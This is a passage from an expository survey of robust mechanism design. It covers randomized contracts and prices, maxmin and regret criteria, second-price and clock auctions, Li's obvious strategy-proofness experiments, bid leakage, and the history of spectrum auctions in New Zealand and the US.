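over all shares a between 0 and 1. In the example, U(a) = 4a − 1. The maximum is at a share of about 0.618, and the guarantee is about 1.53, compared with 1 for the half share. To achieve it, the principal draws a share between 0 and 0.618, with density proportional to 1/(1 − a). The guarantee follows in four steps:

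1. Let e(a) be the average output of the action that the agent chooses at share a. If his share rises by a tiny amount d, his payoff rises by e(a)d, since he would gain that much without changing his action.
2. His payoff at a share of zero is zero, because he can do nothing. His payoff at 0.618 is therefore the sum of all these small gains.
3. The principal keeps (1 − a)e(a) at share a. The density cancels the factor 1 − a, so her average earnings are proportional to the same sum, and therefore to the agent's payoff at the top share.
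4. Unknown actions can only raise that payoff, which is at least 4 × 0.618 − 1, or 1.47. Dividing by −ln(1 − 0.618), or 0.96, makes the probabilities add up to one and gives 1.53.

Kambhampati and colleagues also construct an environment in which no contract earns more than 1.53. For each share a in the lottery, the agent's best action yields 1.53/(1 − a) on average, so the principal earns 1.53 whichever of these shares she offers.

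The lottery has a cost when the model is right:

| What the agent can do besides the known action and nothing | Bonus of 1.01 | Half share | Lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other action | 2.99 | 2.00 | 1.53 |
| A free action that yields 4 one time in a hundred | 0.03 | 2.00 | 1.53 |
| A free action that yields slightly more than 2 | 2.99 | 1.00 | 1.53 |

The lottery offers the agent less than a quarter of output about 30% of the time, and an agent with no other action then does nothing. If the only possible surprise is the free action that yields slightly more than 2, the half share earns more on average than the lottery unless the chance of that surprise is above about 47%.

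The half share fails if the known action actually costs 2.1, but the lottery still guarantees about 0.39, because it sometimes offers the agent more than the 52.5% he needs.

A lottery can also benefit the agent. Suppose he is also known to have a free action that yields 5/4. A single contract can then guarantee the principal at most 5/4, which the principal gets by paying him almost nothing and accepting the free action. The best lottery guarantees 1.530. It gives the agent a positive share almost every time, and sometimes a share large enough to make the costly action worthwhile.

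A lottery can improve on the guarantee of the best single contract by an arbitrarily large factor. The factor is largest when the known action is barely worth taking. If that action produces an output of 4 at a cost of 3.6, the lottery raises the guarantee about eightfold, but only from 0.01 to 0.08, out of a surplus of 0.4.

### What can change after the draw

Theorists often describe the worst case as a move by an opponent called nature. In Peng and Tang's *Optimal Robust Contract Design* (2024), the principal commits to a lottery over contracts, nature learns the odds and chooses the agent's actions, and the principal then draws a contract. If nature could choose after the draw, no lottery would guarantee the principal more than the best single contract.

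If the worst case could differ with each share drawn, the best lottery would do worse than the half share. Its guarantee in the example would fall from 1.53 to about 0.59, while the half share would still guarantee 1. Likewise, if the buyer's value could depend on the price drawn, the random price's average regret could reach 0.67, compared with 0.5 for the fixed price.

This question goes back to 1961, when Daniel Ellsberg discussed people's reluctance to bet on an urn with an unknown mix of colours. Howard Raiffa suggested tossing a coin to choose which colour to bet on, which gives an even chance of winning whatever the mix. The coin helps only if nobody can change the mix after the toss. Decision theorists have since described consistent preferences both for people who value such a coin toss and for people who do not.

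Kambhampati and colleagues think that a draw made just before the offer should not affect which agent the principal meets or what is technically possible. That seems reasonable for many jobs. The guarantee even covers an agent who looks for shortcuts after learning his share, provided that the share does not affect which shortcuts he could find. But if a firm announces the share before it hires, a 20% share may attract different applicants than a 60% share. The draw then affects what the agent can do, and the higher guarantee no longer holds.

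### One good or several

In a 2017 paper, Carroll considered a seller of several goods who knows how the buyer's value for each good is distributed, but not how the values are related. The best guarantee comes from selling each good separately, at the price that would be best if it were the only good for sale.

Suppose there are two goods, each worth 1 or 2 with equal probability. Selling them separately at 2 each earns 2 on average, however the values are related. A bundle of both goods priced at 3 would earn 2.25 on average if the values were independent, and 3 if exactly one good were always worth 2. But if the two goods are always worth the same, the bundle sells only half the time and earns 1.5 on average. In that case no menu can earn more than 2, so no other way of selling can guarantee more than separate sale.

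A seller who knows less may need random prices again. For example, a seller may know only that a good's value to the buyer lies between 0 and 1 and averages 1/2. At a fixed price p, the worst case is a buyer whose value is either 1 or just below p, and who therefore buys with probability (1/2 − p)/(1 − p). The best fixed price is about 0.29, which guarantees expected revenue of about 0.086.

The seller can instead draw a price p at random between 0.187 and 1, with density 0.596/p. The average revenue from a buyer with value v is then at least 0.596(v − 0.187). This lower bound is linear in v, so its average across buyers depends only on their average value. Since that average is 0.5, the seller is guaranteed average revenue of 0.596 × (0.5 − 0.187), or about 0.187, more than twice the guarantee of the best fixed price.

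Carrasco and colleagues showed in 2018 that random prices can be best for a seller of one good, and Kambhampati and colleagues cite Che and Zhong for the same finding with several goods. Selling goods separately at fixed prices and selling them at random prices can therefore both be robust, depending on what the seller knows.

### When the seller does not know what bidders know

The seller in an auction may know the good's average value but not what the bidders know about it. *Informational Robustness in Mechanism Design* (Brooks and Du, 2025) surveys research that evaluates an auction by its lowest revenue over everything the bidders might know and every equilibrium they might play.

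Brooks and Du defend this standard with a story about Roger Myerson. In the late 1970s, he ran three small auction problems on a computer. In two of them the bidders' values were correlated, and the seller could earn as much as if it knew those values. In the third the values were independent, and the bidders' private information limited the seller's revenue. Myerson built his theory on independent values, and it led to familiar auctions that also work well in other settings, whereas correlated values led to side bets. They conclude that the environments hardest for the designer tend to produce simple rules that still perform well when circumstances change.

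Part of this argument is a theorem that designers can get as close as they like to the best guarantee using only rules where each participant's options can be ranked from least to most eager and the guarantee depends only on the temptation to move up one step. Brooks and Du consider such rules simple, though they admit they have no general definition of simplicity.

The auction example shows how much this sense of "simple" differs from the everyday one. A good is worth either 0 or 1, the same to every bidder, and each bidder names a number. With two bidders and both values equally likely, a bidder's chance of winning is his number divided by the larger of 2.67 and the sum of the two numbers. If both name 1, each has a 37% chance of winning, and the seller keeps the good the rest of the time. A bidder who names the smaller number may still win.

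The good is worth 0.5 on average, and by their formulas this auction guarantees the seller about 0.25. With ten bidders, the best auction of this kind guarantees about 0.38, and this guarantee approaches 0.5 as more bidders join. A first-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays his bid, cannot guarantee this. But the 2.67 depends on the odds that the good is valuable, so the rule is not detail-free.

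In his lecture slides *Informational Robustness in Mechanism Design*, Brooks (2026) calls the approach "overly pessimistic", admits that he is "not sure what to make of randomization", and thinks the profession is "still struggling to justify maxmin". One of his examples illustrates the pessimism. Two parties bargain over a fixed sum, part of which will be lost if they fail to agree, and the designer does not know how they would then divide the rest. If less than a third of the sum would be lost, then under some patterns of information no mechanism ever gets them to agree.

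### Robust by one standard and poor by another

A seller who wants a robust price must still choose what to measure. Anunrojwong, Balseiro and Besbes (2024), in *The Best of Many Robustness Criteria in Decision Making*, compare worst-case revenue, worst-case regret and the worst-case ratio of revenue to a benchmark. For each standard they compute the best pricing rule, which may be random, and score it on all three as a percentage of the best achievable result. The table gives each rule's lowest score across the three standards and the range of cases they tried:

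| What the seller knows, besides an upper limit on values | Rule built for revenue | Rule built for regret | Rule built for ratio | Rule built for all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 58% | 44% | 68% | 92% |
| Mean and variance | 51% | 49% | 71% | 86% |
| Median | 34% | 0% | 41% | 61% |
| Lower limit | 33% | 0% | 31% | 58% |

The random price between 1/e (about 0.37) and 1 shows how a score of zero can arise. If the seller learns that the buyer's value is at least 0.1, this lottery still minimises the maximum regret. But it earns nothing from a buyer with a value of 0.2, because it never charges less than 0.37. Its worst-case revenue is therefore zero, while a fixed price of 0.1 would guarantee 0.1.

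As the last column shows, a seller who knows the mean can use one rule that comes within 8% of the best result on every standard. If the seller knows only the median or a lower limit, even the best compromise can fall about 40% short on some standard.

A guarantee can also be fragile when the uncertainty set is slightly wrong. If the lowest possible value is really 0.099 instead of 0.1, a price of 0.1 guarantees nothing, while a price of 0.09 still works despite the error, as the rebate did on a misspecified menu. Ball and Kattwinkel have proposed a standard that addresses this problem. *Robust Procurement* (Mishra, Patil and Pavan, 2026) describes it as requiring a rule's guarantee to change continuously with the set of models the designer considers possible.

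### Rules that waste money outside the worst case

Another objection to maxmin rules is that they can be weakly dominated: some other rule may do at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Suppose a seller can make a product of quality q at a cost of q²/2, and the buyer values each unit of quality at either 1 or 2. Selling only quality 1, at a price of 1, earns 0.5 whichever value the buyer has, and no menu guarantees more. If the seller adds quality 2 at a price just under 3, a buyer with value 2 switches to it and the seller earns almost 1 instead. The guarantee is still 0.5, so the two menus are equally good by the worst-case standard, and the one with a single product is simpler.

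Bayrak and Bichler (2025) find a similar case in *Distributionally Robust Auction Design with Deferred Inspection*. Their seller holds the buyer's bid as a deposit, later observes what the good was worth to him, and returns part of the deposit if he bid honestly. Two payment rules have the same worst-case guarantee. One is linear, and the other takes as much as possible from every type of buyer. The second can earn more outside the worst case, so a seller who chooses the linear rule for its simplicity may give up revenue.

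In *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms*, Kambhampati (2026) responds by adding tie-breakers. One excludes dominated rules. A stricter one also treats environments that are worse for the designer as infinitely more likely than better ones, which amounts to comparing rules first by their lowest payoff, then by their second lowest, and so on.

In his models of product menus and auctions, the strictest refinement selects efficient rules. It gives priority to the cases that earn the designer little. Here those are the low-value buyers, so the designer won't sacrifice profit from them to extract more from high-value ones. With public goods, the same refinement can lead to severe inefficiency. When many people have to pay for the good, each person's report hardly affects whether it is provided, so people with high values have little reason to admit them. The cases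 with high values then earn the designer little and get priority. To collect more in them, the designer withholds the good in other cases. In a large population, the good is therefore rarely provided unless almost everyone has a high value.

In Mishra and colleagues' model, the designer must get a contract past a sceptical authority, so she first finds the rules with the highest guarantee and then picks the one that does best in the model she believes. When the supplier's costs are unknown but the value of the good is known, she chooses the usual optimal contract with a minimum quantity added. This contract involves no lottery because each extra unit is worth less to the buyer than the one before, which makes a fixed quantity at least as good as a random quantity with the same average. The contract is therefore best whether or not nature moves second.

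They also consider a looser list, which includes every rule whose guarantee is at least a given fraction of the highest. In the example with an output of 4 and a cost of 1, a principal who accepts 90% of the best single-contract guarantee can cut the agent's share from 50% to 40%. If the known action is the agent's only productive one, she then earns 2.4 instead of 2. This seems sensible for a principal with some confidence in her model, and the contract is still a single share that anyone can check.

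### Checking a lottery

An agent who receives a linear contract from the best lottery can understand it as easily as any other, and he does not need to know that the principal drew it at random. For an outsider, the lottery adds what Kambhampati and colleagues call "a new layer of complexity". The formula for the odds is short, but a single contract is almost no evidence that the principal followed it. A 30% share could have come from the lottery or from a principal who wanted to pay 30%.

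Repeated draws can be checked against the promised distribution. Half of the draws in the example should be above about 38%, so ten contracts in a row below that level would occur by chance only about once in a thousand times. Drawing the contract in front of witnesses is a more direct check, but the draw must take place after the agent's opportunities are fixed and before he acts.

Kambhampati and colleagues show that a principal who expects the worst case need not commit to the lottery, because every share in it would then earn her the same amount. But an outsider cannot rely on this, because the principal may privately believe that the agent has no unknown actions. She would then rather pay just over 25%, which would earn her nearly 3 instead of 1.53, and she could claim that the low share came from the draw.

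Sellers can sometimes replace the lottery with a published tariff. Under the random price between 1/e and 1, a buyer with value v gets the good with probability 1 + ln v and pays v − 1/e on average. If the good is divisible and half of it is worth half as much, the seller can offer fractions on the same terms. For example, about 31% of the good would cost 0.13, and all of it would cost 0.63. Each buyer does best by choosing the fraction equal to his probability of getting the good under the lottery, so the maximum regret is still 1/e. Anyone can check the tariff, and the seller doesn't need to keep a random draw secret to get this guarantee.

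An agent who may choose his own share always takes the largest, so a menu of shares would not work the same way. Kambhampati and colleagues show that even random menus cannot improve on the best lottery over single contracts. A firm with many agents could publish the proportion who receive each share, which would let outsiders check the overall pattern. It would still have to assign the shares by lot and explain to two people with the same job why one keeps 20% of what he brings in and the other keeps 60%.

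## Sealed second-price auctions and rising-clock auctions

A seller who does not know what bidders believe about each other can choose a rule under which those beliefs don't matter. The best-known example is the second-price auction, which William Vickrey analysed in 1961. Bidders submit sealed bids, and the winner pays the second-highest bid.

### A bid that does not depend on beliefs

Suppose a bidder values the good at $10. His profit depends on his own bid and on the highest bid by anyone else:

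| Highest rival bid | Profit if he bids $9 | Profit if he bids $10 | Profit if he bids $11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8.00 | $2.00 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| $9.50 | 0 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| $10.50 | 0 | 0 | −$0.50 |
| $12.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a bidder in a sealed second-price auction values the item at $10. If he wins, he pays the second-highest bid, so his own bid affects whether he wins but not the price he pays. Bidding less than $10 changes the outcome only when he would have won at a profit, and bidding more changes it only when he wins at a loss. Bidding his value is therefore a dominant strategy, and he doesn't need to guess what his rivals will do.

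In a first-price auction the winner pays his own bid, so the same bidder has to decide how far below $10 to bid. If he thinks the highest rival bid is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $10, he should bid $5. If he thinks the range is $6 to $10 instead, he should bid $8. His rivals' bids depend on what they expect him to bid, so he also has to consider their beliefs. A seller who wants to predict the revenue has to model the bidders' beliefs about each other and the bids that result.

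The usual model assumes that everyone shares the same beliefs. If two bidders' values are drawn independently from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, each bids half his value in a first-price auction, and first-price and second-price auctions both earn the seller 1/3 on average. In *An Introduction into Robust Mechanism Design*, Bergemann and Morris (2012) report that when Fang and Morris also gave each bidder a noisy signal of his rival's value, the two formats no longer earned the same, and neither always earned more.

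To set the best minimum price in a second-price auction, the seller still has to estimate how bidders' values are distributed. A minimum price of 1/2 raises average revenue from those two bidders to 5/12, but attracting a third bidder raises it further, to 1/2, even with no minimum price. *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li, 2017) cites a 1996 result by Bulow and Klemperer for the point that a simple auction may earn more than a complex optimal one if it draws more participants.

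The argument for honest bidding also assumes that each bidder knows what the item is worth to him. A company bidding for an oil field might change its estimate if it saw its rivals' surveys. Generalised second-price auctions exist for such cases, but *Efficient and Dominance Solvable Auctions with Interdependent Valuations* explains that they generally don't give bidders dominant strategies, and that many of their equilibria are inefficient.

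The model also leaves out bribes. If two bidders value a good at $10 and $8 and bid honestly, the first gains $2 and the second gains nothing. If the first instead pays the second $1 to stay away, the first gets the good for free and gains $9, while the second gains $1.

### Why a seller might insist on dominant strategies

Bergemann and Morris complain that researchers often impose simple rules in a somewhat ad hoc way. They would rather model what the designer doesn't know and see whether simple rules follow. In a 2005 paper, they asked when a designer can secure an outcome regardless of what the participants believe about each other.

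Suppose that bidders know their own values and that honest reporting must be optimal for a bidder whatever he believes about his rivals. He might be certain that they will report one particular list of values, so honesty must be a best response to that list. The same argument applies to every other list, so honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning that it is best whatever the others report.

This argument applies when the outcome may depend on participants' values but not on their beliefs. This restriction is natural for a designer who wants the good to go to whoever values it most. Designers with other goals may do better with rules that use beliefs, such as the compromise voting rule in Börgers and Smith (2011), *Robust mechanism design and dominant strategy voting rules*.

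A seller who wants revenue could also use bidders' beliefs, through side bets. In *Foundations of Dominant-Strategy Mechanisms*, Chung and Ely (2007) ask why such a seller would ever limit itself to dominant strategies. They point out in their 2004 working paper that a seller who knows less would seem to need to ask bidders more questions, about what they believe, what they think others believe, and so on without end. Ignorance should then lead to more complicated auctions.

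When the seller knows how values are distributed but not what bidders believe, the best dominant-strategy auction guarantees the highest worst-case average revenue. Its average revenue is the same whatever bidders believe, so proving this only requires finding one set of beliefs under which no other auction earns more.

Suppose two bidders' values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. If the bidders know this distribution and nothing else about each other, Roger Myerson's theory of optimal auctions implies that no auction earns more than 5/12 on average. A second-price auction with a minimum price of 1/2 earns that much whatever the bidders believe about each other, so no other auction can guarantee more.

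Correlated values are harder, because if bidders know the true distribution, the seller can use side bets to extract their entire surplus. Chung and Ely construct different beliefs for the bidders, under which the best dominant-strategy auction again has the highest expected revenue of any auction, provided their regularity condition holds. With two bidders who each have two possible values, it holds as long as each bidder's low value is below the other's high value. A seller who was certain that bidders held the constructed beliefs would choose the dominant-strategy auction to maximise expected revenue, so in these cases the choice doesn't require a worst-case attitude.

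*On the Foundations of Ex Post Incentive Compatible Mechanisms* (Yamashita and Zhu, 2017) extends the result to some auctions in which one bidder's information affects another's value. In these auctions, honesty is a best response to honest rivals even after everyone's information is revealed, though it need not be a dominant strategy.

Tilman Börgers criticized the argument in a 2017 comment, *(No) Foundations of dominant-strategy mechanisms*, because a dominant-strategy auction, like other maxmin rules, may be weakly dominated. For example, a seller could run a second-price auction with three bidders and offer the first two a bet on whether the third will bid more than $5. The loser pays the winner $1, each pays the seller a fee of 10 cents, and the bet takes place only if both accept. If one thinks the chance is 80% and the other 20%, both expect to gain 50 cents. Nobody's bid in the auction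 affects his own bet, so all three still bid honestly. The seller earns 20 cents more when the two disagree enough to bet, and the same amount otherwise.

One reply is that the bet doesn't raise the seller's guarantee, so Chung and Ely's theorem still holds. Another is that the seller earns nothing from the bet if the bidders are rational, risk-neutral, and start from the same prior, differing only in what they have since learned. The fees make the bet a loss for the two bettors together, so they cannot both be right to accept. Finally, a bettor could bribe the third bidder to change his bid. These replies support the second-price auction as a practical choice, but the worst-case standard alone still doesn't single it out.

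In *Undominated Mechanisms*, Börgers, Li and Wang (2024) turn the objection into a criterion by looking for rules that no other feasible rule dominates. A designer can use this criterion to discard dominated rules, but may still have many left to choose from.

### Bidders who misunderstand the auction

All of these arguments assume that bidders recognise their dominant strategy. In a 1987 experiment, John Kagel, Ronald Harstad and Dan Levin found that people in second-price auctions often bid more than the good was worth to them. They did much better in a clock auction, in which the price rises steadily, bidders drop out when they like, and the last one left wins at the current price.

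In theory, choosing when to drop out is the same decision as choosing a sealed bid. Li explains the difference in behaviour with a stricter form of dominance. Take a strategy S and any other strategy S′, and find each earliest point at which they call for different actions. S is obviously dominant if, at every such point,

best possible payoff from S′ ≤ worst possible payoff from S

where "possible" covers everything that the other participants or chance might do from then on. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if every participant has an obviously dominant strategy whatever his preferences.

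Suppose the clock stands at $6 and the bidder values the good at $10. If he drops out now, he gets 0. If he plans to stay until $10, at worst he drops out then and also gets 0, so staying is obviously right. Once the price reaches $10, staying can do no better than the 0 he gets by dropping out, because he would pay at least what the good is worth to him.

The sealed auction fails this test. For a bidder who values the good at $10, a bid of $11 might win it for almost nothing, a profit of nearly $10, while a bid of $10 might lose and earn nothing. This comparison is misleading because a bid of $10 would also have won at such a low price. But to see this, the bidder has to compare the two bids separately for each set of bids his rivals might make.

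Li proves that if a participant knows only which choices he may face and which outcomes could follow them, an obviously dominant strategy remains dominant in every game he could confuse with the real one. A bidder might mistake a second-price auction for a third-price auction, since in both he either wins and pays no more than his bid, or loses and pays nothing. But overbidding can be sensible in a third-price auction. If he values the item at $10 and his rivals bid $10.50 and $6, a bid of $11 wins at $6 and earns him $4, while a bid of $10 loses. A rising-clock auction has an obviously dominant strategy, so it protects the seller when bidders misunderstand the rules in this way.

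### Li's experiment

Li tested the idea on 144 students at Ohio State University in 2015, in 36 fixed groups of four. Half of the groups played ten second-price auctions for a money prize, and the other half played ten clock auctions. Each student's value was a group amount between $10 and $110 plus a private amount of up to $20, and the student knew only the total.

Each group then played ten rounds of an unfamiliar version, in which a hidden random markup of up to $3 raised the price that the highest bidder had to meet. Honest bidding was still dominant in the sealed version and obviously dominant on the clock. Li measured errors by the average distance between the second-highest bid and the second-highest value, which is how far the bidders' mistakes moved the price:

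| Auction | Rounds | Sealed bids | Clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1–5 | $8.04 | $3.19 |
| Standard | 6–10 | $4.99 | $1.77 |
| With hidden markup | 1–5 | $3.99 | $1.83 |
| With hidden markup | 6–10 | $3.69 | $1.29 |

If everyone had bid honestly, the winner of a standard auction would have made about $4 on average. Even after five rounds of practice, the typical error in the sealed auction was larger than that.

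Li then had the students divide four prizes worth up to $1.25. In one version, they submitted ranked lists, and a computer went through the lists in order of priority, giving each student the remaining prize he had ranked highest. In the other, they took turns picking a prize. Ranking the prizes by value is a dominant strategy, but 36% of the games with lists ended in the wrong allocation, compared with 7% of the games with turns. The most common mistake was to put the second-best prize first.

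Larger stakes didn't help. In 2017, Li recruited another 404 students to play once for prizes of up to $15. Their error rates were 40% with lists and 8% with turns. Li calls the evidence preliminary because he tested only three pairs of mechanisms, but the results are impressively consistent across such different tasks.

### How much of the improvement comes from obviousness

When a clock replaces a sealed auction, bidders watch the price rise, decide as it rises, and see how many rivals are left. Only deciding as the price rises makes honest bidding obviously dominant. A later experiment in Berlin separated the three changes, using Li's instructions and random draws with about 70 students in each format.

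In one new format, students submitted sealed bids and then watched a clock on which the computer dropped them out at their bids. In another, they bid live on a clock that hid how many rivals remained. After the first three rounds, displaying the result on a clock accounted for about half of the total reduction in errors. Bidding live accounted for about 12%, which was not statistically significant. Seeing how many rivals remained while bidding accounted for almost 40%, although a bidder who knows his own value has no use for this information.

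The live clocks did help in the first round, when errors averaged about €6–10, compared with €12–15 for sealed bids. But live bidding had no such advantage when the same students first bid in the version with a hidden markup.

Li's theory correctly predicts which format works better, but it seems to explain only a small part of why experienced bidders do better in that format. A seller who needs sealed bids could get much of the benefit by showing bidders how the auction would have run on a clock. When most bidders enter a sale only once, the first-round advantage matters more, unless they can practise beforehand.

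Li acknowledges that his definition doesn't account for how a game is presented. A multiple-choice mathematics quiz has an obviously dominant strategy, since each question has one correct answer, but the questions can still be hard. The definition also doesn't measure how hard it is to find the right strategy in a long game.

### Stricter and looser kinds of simplicity

In a rising-clock auction, a bidder has to trust himself to drop out later. Marek Pycia and Peter Troyan proposed a stricter standard, strong obvious strategy-proofness, under which the right choice must look best even if the participant makes mistakes afterwards. The clock auction fails this standard because a bidder with a value of $10 who stays in at $6 might forget to drop out and pay $15. Pycia and Troyan also consider people who plan just one step ahead. The clock auction passes that test because a bidder who stays in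 at $6 can plan to leave at the next price.

A take-it-or-leave-it price meets the strictest standard because the buyer makes only one decision. It can also earn nearly as much as the best auction. If two buyers' values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, a seller who offers the good to one buyer at 0.625 and, if he refuses, to the other at 0.5 earns 0.39 on average, compared with 0.42 from the best auction.

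But the seller has to set those posted prices in advance, using the estimated distribution. If the values actually lie between 0 and 0.5, the seller sells nothing, while a second-price auction without a minimum price still earns 0.17 because competition between the bidders sets the price. Posted prices are therefore more exposed to the seller's errors about values, even though they are the easiest rule for buyers to follow.

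In *Strategically Simple Mechanisms*, Börgers and Li (2018) call a mechanism strategically simple if, to choose a strategy, a participant needs beliefs only about the others' preferences, and not about what the others believe. This definition includes every dominant-strategy mechanism and many others.

Suppose one person owns a good that he values at $6 and another would pay $9 for it. If a designer fixes the price at $5, each has a dominant strategy, but the owner refuses to sell. If the owner may name his price, he needs some idea of what the buyer would pay. He doesn't need to know what the buyer thinks of him, because the buyer accepts any price below $9. They may then trade at a price such as $8. A designer can gain flexibility in trade and in voting by allowing rules like this one, which require participants to think about each other's preferences but not about each other's beliefs.

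### What obvious dominance rules out

Li shows that when each participant either gets a good or doesn't, every obviously strategy-proof mechanism is essentially a personal-clock auction. In such an auction, each bidder faces his own price, which can only get worse for him while he stays in and may move differently from everyone else's. Clocks can also run downwards when the designer is buying, as in the US government's purchase of broadcasters' licences. In his 2019 online appendix, Li corrects a corner case of the theorem.

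Some useful rules have no obviously strategy-proof version. One is top trading cycles, in which people exchange goods in circles without money, and each receives his favourite of the goods still available. Honesty is a dominant strategy under this rule. But suppose that Ann, Bob and Carol own one good each and all prefer both of the other goods to their own, and that Ann likes Bob's good best and has to state her preference first.

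If she answers honestly, she is left with her own good when Bob and Carol want each other's. If she claims to prefer Carol's good, she gets it when Carol wants hers. The best result of lying is better than the worst result of honesty, so honesty is not obviously dominant. The same problem arises whichever of the three goes first, and Li proves that no version of the method avoids it for three or more people.

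Similar limits apply to assigning pupils to schools. When a seller has several goods, an obviously strategy-proof mechanism may be unable to give them to the people who value them most, even if each person values a bundle at the sum of his values for the goods in it. But Li reports that if the goods are substitutes and bidders' values are independent, some obviously strategy-proof mechanism achieves at least half of the highest possible expected welfare.

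Giving up half is a large loss when bidders are experts. Li considers the requirement too demanding if bidders are skilled strategists and a trusted third party audits the auction thoroughly. The requirement is more useful for inexperienced bidders or those who cannot check what the auctioneer does.

### Auctioneers who cheat

Anyone can read the rules of a second-price auction, but a bidder who wins with a bid of $10 and is told to pay $9.95 can't tell whether anyone really bid $9.95. If he suspects the auctioneer of inventing such bids, he should bid less than his value.

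Li studies an auctioneer who deals with each bidder privately and can make each bidder only promises whose breach that bidder could detect. Li proves that this auctioneer can achieve exactly the same results as obviously strategy-proof mechanisms. In a rising-clock auction, the auctioneer can still pretend that a rival is bidding, which may raise the price the winner pays. But as long as the auctioneer keeps its promises, a bidder who values the item at $10 does best to stay until the price reaches $10. Pretending is also risky for the auctioneer because it doesn't know when the last real bidder will leave, whereas with sealed bids it knows exactly how far it can raise the price.

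### Bids that leak

*Mechanism Design with Information Leakage* (Häfner, Pycia and Zeng, 2026) considers a different failure of secrecy, in which some bidders see others' bids before choosing their own. Bidders in online auctions can eavesdrop on the network, and fast traders on decentralised cryptocurrency exchanges can see pending orders.

Suppose two bidders with independent uniform values between 0 and 1 enter a first-price auction, and the second sees the first's bid before bidding. The first still does best to bid half his value, whether or not he knows about the leak. The second narrowly outbids him whenever his own value is higher than that bid. The price is half the first bidder's value whoever wins, so average revenue falls from 1/3 to 1/4. A quarter of the time, the good goes to the bidder who values it less.

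In a second-price auction, the second bidder gains nothing from seeing the first bid, because bidding his value is still best. But honest bidding is no longer a dominant strategy for the first bidder. Suppose his value is $10, and his rival would answer a bid of $10 with $9.99 but a bid of $11 with nothing. Then he would do better to bid $11. The rival has no reason to respond this way, so honest bidding is still an equilibrium. In a rising-clock auction, honest bidding remains dominant even if bidders can see and react to each other's moves.

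Häfner and colleagues call an equilibrium leakage-proof if nobody uses leaked information. An equilibrium can be leakage-proof without dominant strategies. In a Dutch auction, for example, the price falls until someone accepts it. If the auctioneer asks bidders one at a time, they make no simultaneous moves that could leak. Bidders must still guess when their rivals will accept, so this auction protects the seller from leaks but not from errors about beliefs. It can also earn the highest possible revenue in cases where a second-price auction cannot. When bidders want several units, leakage-proof rules sometimes earn more than any dominant-strategy rule.

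Bidders may also be wrong about the leaks. Häfner and colleagues find that a designer who wants an efficient outcome can still rely on leakage-proof rules, without knowing what the mistakes are. A seller who wants to maximize revenue can't rely on these rules, because a seller who knows how bids leak and what bidders wrongly believe about the leaks can earn more than the maximum in the standard model without leaks.

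These beliefs affect revenue in a first-price auction with a minimum price. With two bidders whose values are uniform between 0 and 1 and a minimum of 1/2, a bidder with a value of 1 bids 0.625 if everyone thinks bids are secret. If he thinks his rival will see his bid, he bids only 0.5, because the higher price would outweigh the better chance of winning. A seller who tries to profit from such mistakes needs to know which bidders hold which beliefs, and a seller who gets this wrong can lose revenue that a second-price auction would have secured.

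## Spectrum auctions from New Zealand to the US incentive auction

In 1990, New Zealand began selling rights to radio frequencies by second-price tender, with separate sealed bids for each lot. Radio Spectrum Management, the national regulator, recounts in *About spectrum auctions* that Parliament had created the rights a year earlier without prescribing a way to sell them. The format looked sound in theory, but some of the prices were embarrassingly low. John McMillan, an economist who advised the US government on its spectrum sales, reported in 1994 that one firm bid NZ$100,000 and paid NZ$6, and another bid NZ$7 million and paid NZ$5,000.

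The public could see such gaps because the government published the bids. *Radio Frequency Tendering*, a 1990 notice in the New Zealand Gazette, lists them lot by lot. For the first lot, Broadcast Communications Limited offered $307,700 and Telecom $45,000. The gaps exaggerate what the government lost, since a firm that had to pay its own bid and expected no serious rival would never have offered NZ$7 million. But the government had set no minimum prices, so the price could be very low where only one firm was seriously interested. A second-price auction can do without estimates of bidders' values only if competition sets the price.

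The theory behind the format also treated each lot as if it were the only one for sale. Suppose two identical licences are for sale, and three firms want one each, which they value at $10 million, $8 million and $6 million. If the two firms with the highest values both bid for the first licence, it sells for $8 million. The third firm gets the second licence for nothing, although the firm that lost the first would have paid more for it. A firm that bids for both licences may win both and have to pay for one it can't use. Honest bidding is a dominant strategy in each auction taken separately, but that result doesn't help a firm choose which auctions to enter.

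Firms also had little experience in valuing spectrum. In *Experience with spectrum tendering in New Zealand*, Shafi, Milner and colleagues (1991), who worked for Telecom, were still asking how a buyer could value it. New Zealand later switched to tenders in which winners paid their own bids. This hid the gaps between bids and prices, but firms still had to choose their lots blindly.

### The simultaneous auction of 1994

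The US Congress allowed the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to auction licences in 1993. Existing theory mostly covered sales of a single item, and Brock's *Sophisticated Economics for Complex Regulatory Reform* calls it "inadequate to directly determine the auction format". The FCC adopted a design by Paul Milgrom and Robert Wilson, after whom the Wilson doctrine is named. The Technology Policy Institute's *Beauty Contests to Auctions* (2024) also gives much of the credit to Evan Kwerel, an FCC economist.

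In their simultaneous ascending auction, all licences are for sale at once over many rounds. After each round, everyone sees the highest bid on every licence and can raise the bid on any of them. Bidding closes on all licences together when a round passes with no new bid on any licence. An activity rule requires firms to bid from the start if they want to bid later. In the example, the firm that loses the first licence can turn to the second, and both prices rise to about $6 million, where the third firm gives up. The FCC does not need to know what any licence is worth, and bidders can follow the whole process.

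The alternative was package bidding, in which a firm can offer one price for a group of licences and pay nothing unless it wins them all. The designers worried about the number of possible packages, which is 1,023 for ten licences and about a million billion for fifty. They also worried that package bids would give large firms an advantage. Suppose a national firm bids $10 million for a pair of licences, and two local firms value one licence each at $6 million. The local firms should win, because their values add up to $12 million. But if each has bid $4 million, each would like the other to add the missing $2 million. Neither may raise its bid, and the national firm would then win.

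Without package bids, the national firm instead risks paying $5 million for one licence and then losing the other, without which the first is of little use. A simultaneous auction also gives firms a reason to bid for fewer licences than they want. If two firms each value two identical licences at $10 million per licence, competing for both drives the price of each licence to $10 million and leaves neither firm with a profit, but the price can stay near zero if each firm settles for one. The format is transparent and demands little of the regulator, but a firm that wants several licences has no dominant strategy.

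### Buying back television channels

By 2012, mobile companies wanted frequencies that television stations were using. Congress authorised an "incentive auction" in which the FCC would buy licences from broadcasters in a reverse auction, move the remaining stations into fewer channels, and sell the cleared frequencies to mobile companies in a forward auction. It ran for 13 months in 2016–17. The consultants who designed the auction wrote much of the analysis of it, including Milgrom and Segal's *Clock Auctions and Radio Spectrum Reallocation* (2019).

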